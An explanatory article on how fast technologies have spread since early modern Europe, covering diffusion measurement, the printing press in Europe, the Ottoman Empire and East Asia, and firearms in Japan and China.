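# How fast technology has spread since early modern Europe, and whether the pace has been accelerating

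## What technology diffusion is and how its speed is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries after its first use. Economists and historians study it because an invention changes little until people other than its inventors adopt it, and because the time this takes has varied enormously. Some techniques from early modern Europe reached other continents within a few years, while others took more than three centuries. The common assumption that the pace has quickened since then is hard to test, because "spread" can mean one working machine in a capital city or a machine in most homes, and the second can come a century after the first.

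Whether diffusion has accelerated affects what forecasters should expect from artificial intelligence. A forecaster who relies on the printing press or the steam engine as a precedent will expect most countries to have decades to adjust and poor countries to wait decades for the benefits. If newer technologies spread faster, those precedents are misleading guides. If newer technologies only arrive faster, without people using them much, the early popularity of generative AI is weak evidence of how widely it will eventually be used.

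### Early modern Europe and its Asian predecessors

Early modern Europe means roughly Europe from 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg was setting up his press in Mainz, to 1800. Techniques spread mainly when the people who practised them moved. According to *Technology as a factor in European history*, a survey in European History Online, craftsmen passed on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and quite often it died with them. Even so, printing, mechanical clocks and cannon founding spread through Europe's core regions within a few generations.

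Several of these technologies had Asian predecessors. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into woodblocks by the ninth century, Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean printers cast metal type before Gutenberg did. Gunpowder and the earliest guns also came from China. Healers in China and India inoculated people against smallpox well before Edward Jenner introduced his vaccine. Europeans therefore often carried abroad one version of a technique that others already had. A late date for the European press in China measures only when that press was adopted, since the Chinese had already been printing books for centuries.

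At least part of Asia was about level with Europe in technology in 1500. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports scores for that year based on 24 technologies, each marked present or absent in the territory of a modern country. Europe averaged 0.87 out of 1 and Asia 0.66, but the highest-scoring Asian territory, at 0.88, was slightly above the European average. The two continents had tied on a shorter list of technologies for the beginning of the Common Era. These scores record only whether a technology was present, so a territory with one workshop gets the same mark as a territory with a thousand.

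### Arrival, local production and intensity of use

Five terms distinguish the different meanings of "spread". Invention happens when someone first makes a technology work. Arrival is the first sustained use in a country, even on a small scale. The adoption lag is the number of years between invention and arrival. Local production begins when people in the country can make the technology themselves and no longer depend on imports. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology after arrival, usually relative to rich countries.

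The telephone in India shows that a technology can reach a country quickly and still spread slowly within it. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Exchanges opened in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay on 28 January 1882, and the Calcutta exchange had 93 subscribers by the end of June, according to *History & Growth of Calcutta Telephones*, a company history from BSNL, India's state telephone operator. The adoption lag was thus about six years, which would be respectable today. But the number of telephones then grew slowly. The government and the licensed companies together had roughly 37,000 in 1924, according to figures from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Humboldt-India-Project*. MOSPI, the Indian statistics ministry, counts about 80,000 in 1948, or fewer than one for every 4,000 people. In 1994, 112 years after the exchanges opened, the Government of India's *National Telecom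 Policy 1994* gave a density of 0.8 telephones per hundred people, against a world average of 10.

Local production of a technology can similarly lag behind its arrival. Headrick (1988), in *The Tentacles of Progress*, argued that European empires shipped large amounts of equipment and many experts to Asia and Africa but kept this geographic transfer separate from what he called cultural diffusion, so colonies received railways and telegraphs without becoming industrial economies. According to Epstein's *Book Review*, part of his explanation was that industrial machinery had become so different from craft work that a craftsman's old skills no longer helped him copy it.

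### The S-curve

Within one country or region, the share of potential users who have taken up a technology usually climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Economists describe this S-curve with the logistic function:

$$\text{share} = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *t* is time in years, counted from any convenient date. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles, which may be well below 100%. The slope *b* sets the speed. The constant *a* shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Adoption reaches half the ceiling at *t* = −*a*/*b*.

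The curve has this shape because growth in any year is proportional to both the share already reached and the distance left to the ceiling. While users are few, their number grows at a rate close to *b*, or about 10% a year when *b* is 0.1. Growth slows near the ceiling because few potential users remain.

Rewriting the formula as ln(share / (*K* − share)) = *a* + *bt* makes it possible to convert *b* into years. The right-hand side rises by *b* each year. The left-hand side is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, when the share is 10% of the ceiling *K*, and about +2.2 when it is 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*b* years. That is 44 years if *b* is 0.1 and about 9 years if *b* is 0.5. This time does not depend on *K*, so a technology that stalls in a third of homes can have a faster curve than one that slowly reaches all of them. A description of diffusion therefore needs both the speed and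 the ceiling.

Comin and Mestieri point out that several mechanisms produce the same logistic curve, so a good fit does not show why people adopted when they did. In epidemic models, people hear about the technology from those who already use it, so news travels slowly until there are many users. In probit models, firms differ in their costs or expected profits, and each adopts once doing so is profitable. In herd models, a few pioneers experiment and everyone else copies them.

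### Hybrid corn in the United States

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) gave the S-curve its standing in economics. Hybrid corn is bred by crossing inbred lines of the plant, and it yields some 15 to 20% more than ordinary open-pollinated corn. Griliches took the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts within them, and fitted a logistic curve to each area. He dated the start of the process to the year in which an area reached 10% of its ceiling, because a logistic curve has no starting point. The areas differed in start date, slope and ceiling, as five of the states show. The fourth column is calculated from his slopes using the 4.4/*b* rule.

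| State | Start | Slope *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Pennsylvania | 1939 | 0.48 | 9.2 | 95% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Tennessee began about five years before Georgia, but on these numbers it reached 90% of its ceiling only about a year sooner. Georgia therefore ranks behind Tennessee by start date but ahead of it by speed.

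Griliches explained all three differences by profit, though not always the profit of the same group. The start date depended on the profits of seed producers. He described hybrid corn as more a method of inventing than a single invention, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region. They started where the market was densest. The key breeding work took place in Connecticut, but commercial production took off in the Corn Belt of the Midwest. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s, so we can infer little from their late start about how willing they were to change.

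The slope and the ceiling depended on farmers. If hybrids raise yields by 20% everywhere, a field that yielded 50 bushels an acre gains 10, and one that yielded 20 gains only 4. Bigger gains are worth more and easier to notice. Using two stand-ins for profitability, the average yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm, Griliches could account for about 66% of the variation in slopes between states and 71% of the variation in ceilings. For the smaller districts, he could account for only 39% of the variation in ceilings, even after adding a measure of farm capital.

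Griliches's evidence has some weaknesses. He had three sets of data on how much extra corn hybrids produced, but he found no relationship between them, so he relied on yields from before hybrids were introduced. He also reported that the officials who compiled the acreage figures had instructions amounting to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data", so their adjustments may account for some of the smoothness in the data, though he thought the effect was small. For year-to-year changes within Kansas, profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points to what a simple time trend already explained, so the case for profit rests on comparisons between places.

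Sociologists of the time preferred to explain adoption by education, status and personality. In a later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) replied that such traits may well determine which farmers adopt first but tend to cancel out across whole regions. He conceded that his explanation and theirs are hard to separate, since poor corn land and poor people usually went together in the United States. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, in Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas, where the land was bad for corn and adoption was slow, although farmers were not especially poor.

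### Measuring the gap between countries in years

Few technologies have records as good as those for American corn. Counting adopters also doesn't show how much each one uses the technology. A firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with a computer on every desk. To compare many countries, economists therefore use national figures such as kilowatt-hours of electricity per person, though the units differ from one technology to another.

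Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, avoided this problem by converting every measure into years. The usage lag is how many years earlier the leading country, in practice the United States, used a technology as intensively as the follower does now. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, note that Vietnam's use of personal computers in 1994 matched the American level of 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. They describe the measure as computers per person, but their graph plots computers relative to GDP, which is an easier standard for a poor country to meet. Older technologies can have much longer lags. Uruguay's electricity output per person in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years.

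This measure has two limits that affect any claim about acceleration. A usage lag can hardly exceed the age of the technology, so a young technology will show short lags even if it is spreading no faster than its predecessors did. American data can also be missing for a technology's early years. If a country's use is below the lowest level recorded in the United States, researchers can give only a minimum for the lag. Comin and colleagues found that many developing countries trailed less in computing and mobile phones than in electricity or cars, but said they could not tell whether the difference was real or resulted from the missing early data.

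A usage lag also mixes late arrival with thin use. To separate them, Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used a different curve, which for one technology in one country looks like this in simplified form:

$$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so the bracket holds the years since arrival. A low *β*₁ means that the country uses little of the technology at every stage. The coefficient *β*₂ sets the long-run trend, and *β*₃ sets the strength of the early surge. The surge fades as the last term's contribution to annual growth falls from about *β*₃/5 five years after arrival to *β*₃/50 after fifty years. Low use that is still rising quickly therefore probably means that the technology arrived recently,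 while low use that is growing steadily probably means that the country has had it for a long time without using it much.

In the 2014 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri compared two pairs of countries in this way. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lay 131 years to the right of Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for computers lay only 11 years to the right of the American one. The vertical gap, however, was larger for computers. Converted from logarithms, Britain had about two and a half times as much steam and motor shipping relative to GDP as Indonesia at the same stage, whereas the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

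Researchers infer this kind of adoption lag from the bend in later data, so it may not match the date in historical records. The average lag across 25 technologies and 139 countries was 42 years. Historians can date the telephone's arrival in India to a particular Saturday in January 1882, but the statistical method estimates that date from growth in the number of lines. The estimate will be wrong if something other than a late start held down that growth for decades.

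## The printing press, 1450 to the nineteenth century

Gutenberg's method of printing reached about 200 European cities within fifty years, Mexico in about ninety, and the Turkish-speaking Muslims of Istanbul in about 280. These figures are not a reliable measure of how receptive each place was, because the Spanish did not land in Mexico until 1519, and Jewish refugees were printing in Istanbul by 1493. China and Japan took longer still, mostly because their printers already had a method that suited them better.

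### What had to travel

Europeans had long used screw presses for wine and oil, and a good carpenter could build one, but the type was much harder to make. A type-founder cut each letter in relief on a steel punch, struck the punch into softer metal to make a mould, and cast copies of the letter from it, all exactly the same height. The metal had to flow well, set hard and keep its shape as it cooled, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. According to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), the recipe remained a trade secret until 1540, when an Italian handbook on metalworking gave the first known published account. To produce a saleable book, printers also needed an oily ink, because a scribe's watery ink does not cling to metal, and people who could ink the type evenly, correct Latin and find buyers.

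Economists call skill of this kind, which people learn by practice and carry with them, tacit knowledge. Cipolla (1972), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Early Modern Europe*, argued that innovations had always spread mainly through "the migration of people". Guild rules encouraged such migration in many trades. *Science and Technological Change in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* (Hansen, Janáč and colleagues, 2023) describes how craftsmen often had to spend years travelling before they could become masters.

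Later research has mostly supported Cipolla. Lissoni (2016), in *Migration and Innovation Diffusion*, notes that cities offered foreign craftsmen temporary monopolies, the ancestors of modern patents, in exchange for training local apprentices. These schemes struggled where good materials and skilled workers were scarce, so some craftsmen brought their employees and extended families. Other historians objected that migrants sometimes went where an industry was already thriving and learned from the locals. A study by Hornung, which Lissoni describes, avoids this problem because the Huguenots, Protestants who fled France after 1685, could not choose where to live in Prussia. Its ruler sent them to towns that the Thirty Years War had emptied. As late as 1802, textile workers were more productive in the towns that had received more Huguenots, and Hornung found no such effect in other industries.

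### From Mainz to 205 cities

In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and they tried to keep the method secret. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take the man's press apart before the heirs could get hold of it. But the method spread as apprentices left to set up their own shops, and more printers scattered after soldiers sacked Mainz in 1462. Printers were at work in Rome by 1467, Venice by 1469, Paris by 1470 and Westminster by 1476.

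Nearly all the printers who founded presses before 1500 were Germans, and most had learned from Gutenberg's circle or from its former apprentices. They needed a town with steady demand and a wealthy backer, and some wandered for years looking for a patron. Dittmar puts the cost of a full set of equipment at four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, and the printer had to buy paper long before he sold any books.

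By 1500, 205 cities had had a press. The share this represents depends on which cities are counted. Dittmar has summarised it as some 200 of more than 1,000 historic cities, but his full article lists 1,811, of which 11% had a press. That list includes every place that reached 5,000 inhabitants at any time between 1000 and 1800, and many of these were still tiny in 1500. Among the 454 cities whose growth between 1500 and 1600 he could measure, 30% had adopted printing, and those cities had 58% of the group's population in 1500. Even so, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press.

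Dittmar used these data to estimate how printing affected cities. He had no income figures by city, so he used population, reasoning that early modern cities grew by attracting migrants. His main finding is that cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them. A regression controlling for size, ports, rivers, universities and political status gives a smaller advantage of 0.19 log points, or about 21%. The same cities had no significant advantage in the previous century.

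Printers might have picked towns with good prospects. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city got a press but should not otherwise affect its growth. Doubling the distance lowered the chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points. When he used only the differences in adoption explained by distance, the growth advantage rose to 0.58 log points. This seems to be the source of the 60% figure, though 0.58 log points is equivalent to 78%. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg had no significant effect.

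The 60% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1% to more than 200%. The check on earlier growth is also weaker than it first appears, because cities nearer Mainz grew faster between 1400 and 1500 too. The estimated margin was larger than in the following century, but so noisy that it could easily be chance. The gains were also concentrated in ports. In a smaller sample of cities with continuous records, inland cities with early presses had no clear advantage, and only 16 of the early adopters were ports. There is stronger evidence that a city's chance of getting a press depended on how far it was from the people who knew how to print.

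### Presses overseas

Outside Europe, the first presses generally came with missionaries or colonial governments.

| Place | First press with movable type | Who ran it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 1539 | Juan Pablos, an Italian working for a Seville printer | Books for the bishop and missionaries |
| Goa | 1556 | Jesuits | Their college and missions |
| Lima | 1584 | Antonio Ricardo, an Italian who had printed in Mexico | Catechisms in Spanish, Quechua and Aymara |
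| Kyushu, Japan | 1590–91 | Jesuits | Seminaries and converts |
| Manila | about 1604 | Chinese Christians working with Dominican friars | Missionary books |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1639 | Stephen Daye, a locksmith | The colony's government, churches and college |
| Tranquebar, south India | 1712–13 | Lutheran missionaries | Christian books in Tamil |
| Rio de Janeiro | 1808 | The Portuguese royal government | Official business |

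Some lists give 1544 for Mexico, probably because the oldest Mexican book to survive complete carries that date.

An adoption lag that starts in 1450 is misleading for most of these places. Of Mexico's 89 years, 69 had passed before Cortés landed. A fairer measure is how long a colony waited once Europeans governed it. Massachusetts waited nine years after the Puritans founded Boston, Mexico City 18 years after the Spanish conquest, and Brazil more than 250 years after Portugal sent its first governor. A printer set up in Rio in 1747, but the Portuguese crown soon shut him down, so distance and lack of skill explain little of Brazil's delay. Legal printing began there only when the royal court fled to Brazil to escape Napoleon.

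Most of these presses also did little to spread the craft of printing among the local population. Japan's rulers expelled the missionaries in 1614, and the Jesuits shipped their press to Macau. Goa has no known printing between 1674 and 1821. Manila is a partial exception, since a Tagalog printer, Tomás Pinpin, was producing books there by 1610.

In the 1670s Bhimji Parekh, a merchant who worked with the English East India Company, paid for the Company to send a printer to Bombay because he wanted to print Indian texts in Indian characters. The printer could not make the type, so Parekh had to ask for a type-founder as well, and little seems to have come of the project. Indian-owned presses became established only in the early nineteenth century, about 250 years after the Jesuits began printing in Goa. One of the first was Fardunji Marzban's, in Bombay in 1812.

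In British North America the colonists did the printing themselves, so the press became established at once, but they bought nearly all their type from Europe until the 1770s. The first lasting American type foundry opened in Philadelphia in 1796, more than 150 years after Daye's press.

### The Ottoman Empire

The best-known case of slow adoption is the Ottoman Empire, although its rulers took up firearms quickly. The date printing arrived there depends on whose printing one counts. Two brothers who had left Spain and printed in Naples published a Hebrew law book in Istanbul in December 1493, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*. For Jewish readers in the city, the lag was therefore 43 years, counting from 1450. An Armenian who had learned the trade in Italy opened a press in 1567, and a Greek who had worked in London followed in 1627, though Jesuit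 opponents got his press closed within a year. Migrants of the kind Cipolla describes had thus brought printing to Istanbul early.

In July 1727, 277 years after the printing press appeared in Europe, Sultan Ahmed III licensed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, and his partner Said Efendi to print in Turkish, which Ottomans wrote in Arabic letters. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, calls theirs the first press that Muslims founded and ran anywhere in the Islamic world. It employed Jewish and Armenian craftsmen and published its first book, a dictionary, in 1729.

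#### Was there a ban?

Many histories attribute the delay to a decree making printing punishable by death, which Bayezid II supposedly issued in 1485 and Selim I renewed in 1515. Nobody has found either text. Blair (2023) recounts how the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the citations to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable travel writer who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. Schwartz could confirm only two decrees from sultans about printing, and neither banned it. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the other was Müteferrika's licence. In the late seventeenth century, Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, also denied that any prohibition existed.

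Müteferrika's conduct also suggests that no one took a ban on printing seriously. *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)* (Sabev, 2019) shows that he printed a map in 1719, used a Jewish printer's workshop for years, and enclosed sample pages of the dictionary when he finally applied for permission. He probably would not have done this if he had expected to be executed for printing.

Even without a decree, an informal barrier may have kept Muslims from printing. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin accept that the edict is doubtful but think some severe restriction existed. They point out that the 1727 licence describes printing as something "unveiled like a bride", and that printers inside the empire produced no books in Arabic script before the eighteenth century. There are also stories of officials throwing imported printing equipment into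 the sea, but according to İstanbul Tarihi these are impossible to verify.

#### Rulers and religious legitimacy

Coşgel and colleagues offer the most worked-out explanation. A sultan collected taxes more cheaply if his subjects thought he had a right to rule, and religious scholars were the people who told them so. The scholars' authority rested on teaching by word of mouth, which cheap books might undermine. In their model the ruler's revenue is:

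$$R = \beta_0 S_0\,\theta e^{\gamma\theta}$$

*S*₀ is what the economy produces without the new technology, and *β*₀ sets the baseline for the share the ruler can collect. *θ* measures how fully people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) to a maximum (no restrictions), and output grows in proportion to it. *γ* is the technology's effect on legitimacy, which is negative if the technology makes people less willing to pay.

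Revenue rises with *θ* only while 1 + *γθ* is positive. Suppose free printing would double output, so that *θ* can reach at most 2. If *γ* is above −0.5, the ruler gains most by allowing unrestricted printing. If *γ* is between −1 and −0.5, he does best by allowing printing only up to *θ* = −1/*γ*. If *γ* is below −1, he loses from any printing and suppresses it. Guns strengthened the sultan's hold, so *γ* was positive for guns. According to the same argument, European rulers depended less on the Church by 1450, and Ottoman rulers depended less on religious scholars by the 1720s, when provincial notables had become an alternative source of support.

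The theory explains why sultans tolerated Hebrew and Armenian presses, whose books Muslims could not read, and why the licence of 1727 excluded religious works. Its weakness is that nobody can measure *γ*. The model shows that suppression could have been rational, but the documents needed to establish whether it happened are missing.

The behaviour of Ottoman religious scholars also casts doubt on the claim that they opposed printing. The chief mufti ruled in favour of the press before the sultan licensed it, senior scholars checked its proofs, and two former judges took it over after Müteferrika died in 1747. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) finds that scholars and calligraphers worked throughout the state press of the early nineteenth century, where they complained about foreigners getting the jobs rather than about printing.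 But all of this dates from the 1720s or later, so it is little evidence of what their predecessors would have tolerated in 1550.

#### Scribes, script and demand

The scribes' interests probably shaped the terms of the licence more than its date. The government kept religious books out of print, which left the copyists their main business. İstanbul Tarihi repeats an estimate of 80,000 copyists in the empire, 6,000 of them in Istanbul, and compares them with 6,000 Parisian scribes and illustrators who supposedly revolted against the press. Neither figure seems very reliable. Coşgel and colleagues say the Paris scribes delayed printing by 20 years, but Dittmar found no notable resistance from scribes. Paris got its press in 1470, and the average early adopter in Dittmar's data got one in 1476, so any delay in Paris must have been short.

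Arabic script was difficult to print with movable type, but not impossible. Most letters join to their neighbours and change shape according to their position, so a printer needs several hundred different pieces of type instead of a few dozen. Italian printers were printing in Arabic in the sixteenth century, and Christians in Aleppo were doing so by 1706. The results looked crude to readers used to fine calligraphy. Lithography, a German invention of the 1790s, prints from a drawing on stone and can therefore reproduce handwriting. Iranian printers, who had started with type around 1817, had largely switched to lithography by the 1850s, which suggests that the crude look of type mattered.

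Demand is harder to judge. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that only 2 or 3% of Ottoman subjects could read as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30% of people in sixteenth-century Western Europe. But they add that no systematic study supports the comparison, and that a lack of printed books may have kept literacy low. İstanbul Tarihi notes that printers in Istanbul could sell Hebrew or Greek books to readers abroad, but few people outside the empire read Turkish.

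The best evidence of sales is the stock that Müteferrika left when he died, which Sabev found listed in an Istanbul archive. Only one of the 500 copies of the dictionary remained, but half the copies of a celebrated geography were unsold. By Sabev's figures, which include one assumed print run, Müteferrika had printed about 8,700 copies of fourteen titles, and about 2,260 were left. Roughly three-quarters had gone, which is respectable, though a long history printed in 1741 did worse, with some 300 copies left of an assumed 500. Sales of the fourteen titles averaged only about 360 copies a year for the whole empire.

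Müteferrika's successors managed one reprint before they gave up. A second attempt in the 1780s lost money and continued only when the state agreed to pay. If a ban had been suppressing strong demand for printed books, that demand should have appeared after printing was licensed in 1727. This evidence is limited because the press could not sell the religious books that people were most likely to want. Even so, weak demand for the legal books explains the seventy years after the licence better than any explanation centred on the sultans.

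In the Ottoman Empire too, printing was slow to come into heavy use after it arrived. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing there to the nineteenth century. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* identifies Cairo as the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, with government printing from the 1820s and commercial presses from the 1850s.

Schwartz also objected to asking why Ottomans did not print. In the abstract of her article on the ban, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argued that the question takes Europe's experience as the norm and assumes that print was bound to transform any society. That goes a little far, since it is reasonable to ask why neighbours in the same city used different tools. But she was right that relying on a manuscript trade that supplied its readers adequately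 was not a failure.

### Woodblocks in China and Japan

Her objection is even stronger for East Asia, where printing was much older. In woodblock printing, a copyist writes out a page on thin paper, a carver pastes it face down on a block and cuts away everything but the strokes, and a printer inks the block and rubs paper against it with a brush. This process requires no press, type metal or foundry.

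Chinese was hard to print with movable type because it has so many characters. A European printer could work with a hundred or so different pieces, while a Chinese printer needed thousands, with many copies of the common ones. Wang Zhen, a Chinese official, had more than 60,000 wooden characters made around 1300, and the imperial printing office in Beijing commissioned about 250,000 in the 1770s. An emperor or a large workshop could afford this, but a village printer could not. Finding each character and putting it back also took time. Matteo Ricci, a Jesuit who lived in China from 1582 to 1610, thought that a Chinese carver could finish a woodblock about as fast as a European compositor could set and correct a page.

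Blocks also suited the way publishers sold books. A printer using movable type had to guess demand, because he broke up each page to reuse the letters and had to set the whole text again to print more copies. A publisher with blocks could print a few dozen copies, store the blocks, and print more on request, even decades later. This avoided losses like Müteferrika's unsold stock. Blocks could also reproduce pictures and different styles of writing at little extra cost, and carvers could travel with a few tools. Missionaries saw these advantages too, and the first books printed in Manila, in 1593, came from woodblocks.

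Chinese printers did use movable type for some publications. The official gazette in Beijing switched to it in 1638 because old news did not need reprinting, and printers of family genealogies, which sold in very small editions, often used it too.

Japan is the most informative case because its printers adopted movable type and then dropped it. Soldiers returning from the invasion of Korea in the 1590s brought back Korean type and perhaps some people who knew how to use it. For about fifty years the court, the shogun Tokugawa Ieyasu and private publishers produced books with movable type. By the 1650s commercial publishers had returned almost entirely to woodblocks. Their market was growing, and they wanted to reprint popular titles, add small reading marks beside the characters and run cursive text around illustrations, all of which were harder with type.

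Printing in China and Japan shifted from woodblocks towards movable type in the nineteenth century. Around 1860 William Gamble, an American mission printer in China, began using electroplating to make moulds for Chinese type, which removed the need to cut a steel punch for every character. In 1869 he taught the method in Nagasaki to Motoki Shōzō, who founded the modern Japanese type industry. By then printers also needed type because woodblocks were far too slow for daily newspapers, which were printed in runs of thousands against a deadline.

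## Firearms in Asia and the Pacific, 1500 to 1840

Guns spread across Asia much faster than the printing press did. Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese muskets within about two years of first handling one. The Ottoman Empire had guns in the fifteenth century, but Muslims there ran no press until 1727. The gun was invented in China in the late thirteenth century, and after 1500 Asian armies adopted European improvements to it. They copied muskets and cannon far more readily than warships and fortresses.

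### What Europeans had improved

The earliest European handguns, from around 1400, were small cannon on poles. Between about 1450 and 1500 European smiths developed the matchlock, a long gun that fires when a lever lowers a smouldering cord into the priming powder. Founders also learned to cast lighter cannon that an army could move around a battlefield. During the seventeenth century the flintlock, which strikes its own spark, replaced the matchlock in western Europe, so soldiers no longer had to load gunpowder while holding a burning cord.

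Guns also became cheaper. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) compares the prices of weapons with those of similar civilian goods, such as spades, which also need wood, metal and a smith's labour. Relative to a spade, an English pistol cost about six times as much in the mid-sixteenth century as in the early eighteenth. In Frankfurt, productivity in making handguns rose by about 3% a year between 1399 and 1431, mainly because smiths found they could use less copper without the gun blowing up. Few parts of a pre-industrial economy sustained productivity growth above 0.1% a year.

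Hoffman also estimated how fast French infantry could fire, using assumed loading speeds and misfire rates.

| Date | Successful shots per gun per minute | Guns per infantryman | Successful shots per infantryman per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| About 1700 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| About 1750 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The flintlock accounts for only about 13% of this tenfold rise, so an army that copied only the flintlock would have missed most of the gain. The rest came from less conspicuous changes, such as ramrods, paper cartridges and the bayonet. The bayonet let musketeers defend themselves against cavalry, so they no longer needed pikemen to protect them.

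### Japan

The main source for the arrival of muskets in Japan is the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which a Zen monk wrote in 1606 for the ruling family of Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu. *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai 2002) translates the important passages. A large ship put in at the island in the autumn of 1543. It was probably a junk belonging to the Chinese smuggler Wang Zhi, with a few Portuguese on board, though popular histories call it a Portuguese ship. The island's lord, Tanegashima Tokitaka, bought two of their muskets at a very high price, had a retainer learn to mix the powder, and told his blacksmiths to make copies.

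After months of work the smiths had the right shape but could not close the rear end of the barrel, which has to withstand the explosion. According to nippon.zaidan.info, the originals had a threaded bolt, and Japanese smiths did not yet know how to make screws. The next year a blacksmith arrived on another foreign ship and taught the technique to a local man, Yaita Kinbei. Within "a year or so" the island had several dozen new guns. Local production began about two years after the first guns arrived, whereas printers in British North America bought nearly all their type from Europe for more than a century.

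Murai thinks the first visit took place in 1542. A Portuguese account of 1563 gives that year, and the *Teppōki*'s own dates don't quite fit together. One of Tokitaka's retainers had a musket on a ship that sailed for China in 1544, but on the chronicle's dating the first local copies could not have been ready until 1545. The dates conflict only if his musket was a copy. It might have been one of the two originals, though Tokitaka supposedly kept those as household treasures.

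That ship also helped spread the gun when a storm drove it to Izu, near modern Tokyo, on its way home, and the retainer showed people there how to shoot. Within a decade, manufacturing had begun in several regions, mainly in Kyushu and around Osaka and Kyoto, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, by Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). Many of the makers were swordsmiths, who already knew how to work iron and steel to a high standard. Japanese smiths were soon making matchlocks by the thousand, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*.

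Japan's warlords were eager to buy guns because they had been fighting one another since the mid-fifteenth century. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, Oda Nobunaga probably had at least 1,000 gunners. The better-known figure of 3,000 comes from a later retelling. Japanese armies used volley fire, in which one row of musketeers shoots while others reload, and may have discovered it before Europeans did, according to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). Many histories credit Nobunaga with using it first, at Nagashino, but Hoffman notes that recent research casts doubt on whether it was used in that battle.

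Nobunaga and his two successors unified Japan, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, had ended nearly all internal fighting by the 1640s. Hoffman points out that the shoguns disarmed much of the population but kept their own guns and required the regional lords to keep theirs, contrary to a popular story that they banned the gun to preserve the way of the sword. Farmers kept hunting with guns. Muskets fell out of use in battle because there were hardly any battles, and Japanese gunmakers still made matchlocks as their standard gun two centuries after western Europeans had begun to abandon them.

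### China, the Ottomans and the Mughals

Ming China had its own guns but found the Portuguese ones better. The Jiajing emperor (reigned 1522–1566) set up a bureau to make Portuguese-style cannon and train men to use them. The historian Tonio Andrade, quoted in Bookish.Asia's *The Gunpowder Age*, gives the sequence as Portuguese cannon in the early 1500s, Portuguese and Japanese muskets in the middle of the century, and more advanced Western artillery in the 1600s. Some of the musket technology came from Japanese soldiers the Chinese captured in Korea in the 1590s. Chinese officials also had cannon from European shipwrecks salvaged and copied.

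Jesuit missionaries helped the Chinese make cannon in the seventeenth century, although they said they knew the subject only from books. Chinese founders, who were probably as good as any in Europe, did the casting. The Jesuits supplied designs and testing methods that European gunners had worked out over many wars. This codified knowledge could be passed on in writing, and it was useful in China because the founders already had the necessary tacit skills.

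It is harder to say whether China could make guns as cheaply as Europe. Hoffman finds that, relative to food, Chinese muskets in 1619 and 1630 cost three to nine times as much as English or French ones, but he warns that the prices are too few for firm conclusions. The comparison also depends heavily on whether prices are measured relative to food or in silver. In silver, a Chinese matchlock of 1619 cost only about twice as much as an English musket. Indian guns in 1819 cost nearly 50% more than British ones relative to food, but less in silver.

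The Ottomans cast their own artillery and made excellent muskets. Chase (2003), in *Firearms*, quotes a Chinese military manual of 1644 that ranks the Ottoman musket above the European one. Historians disagree about the quality of Ottoman cannon. After the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian founders decided that captured Ottoman guns were fit only for melting down, and even then they had to add better metal. This is good evidence about those guns, but some historians think the overall gap between Ottoman and European cannon was small until the late seventeenth century. The Ottomans kept a more traditional army. Cavalry made up 60 to 75% of it in the early sixteenth century and still 40 to 50% at the end of the seventeenth, compared with 30% in France.

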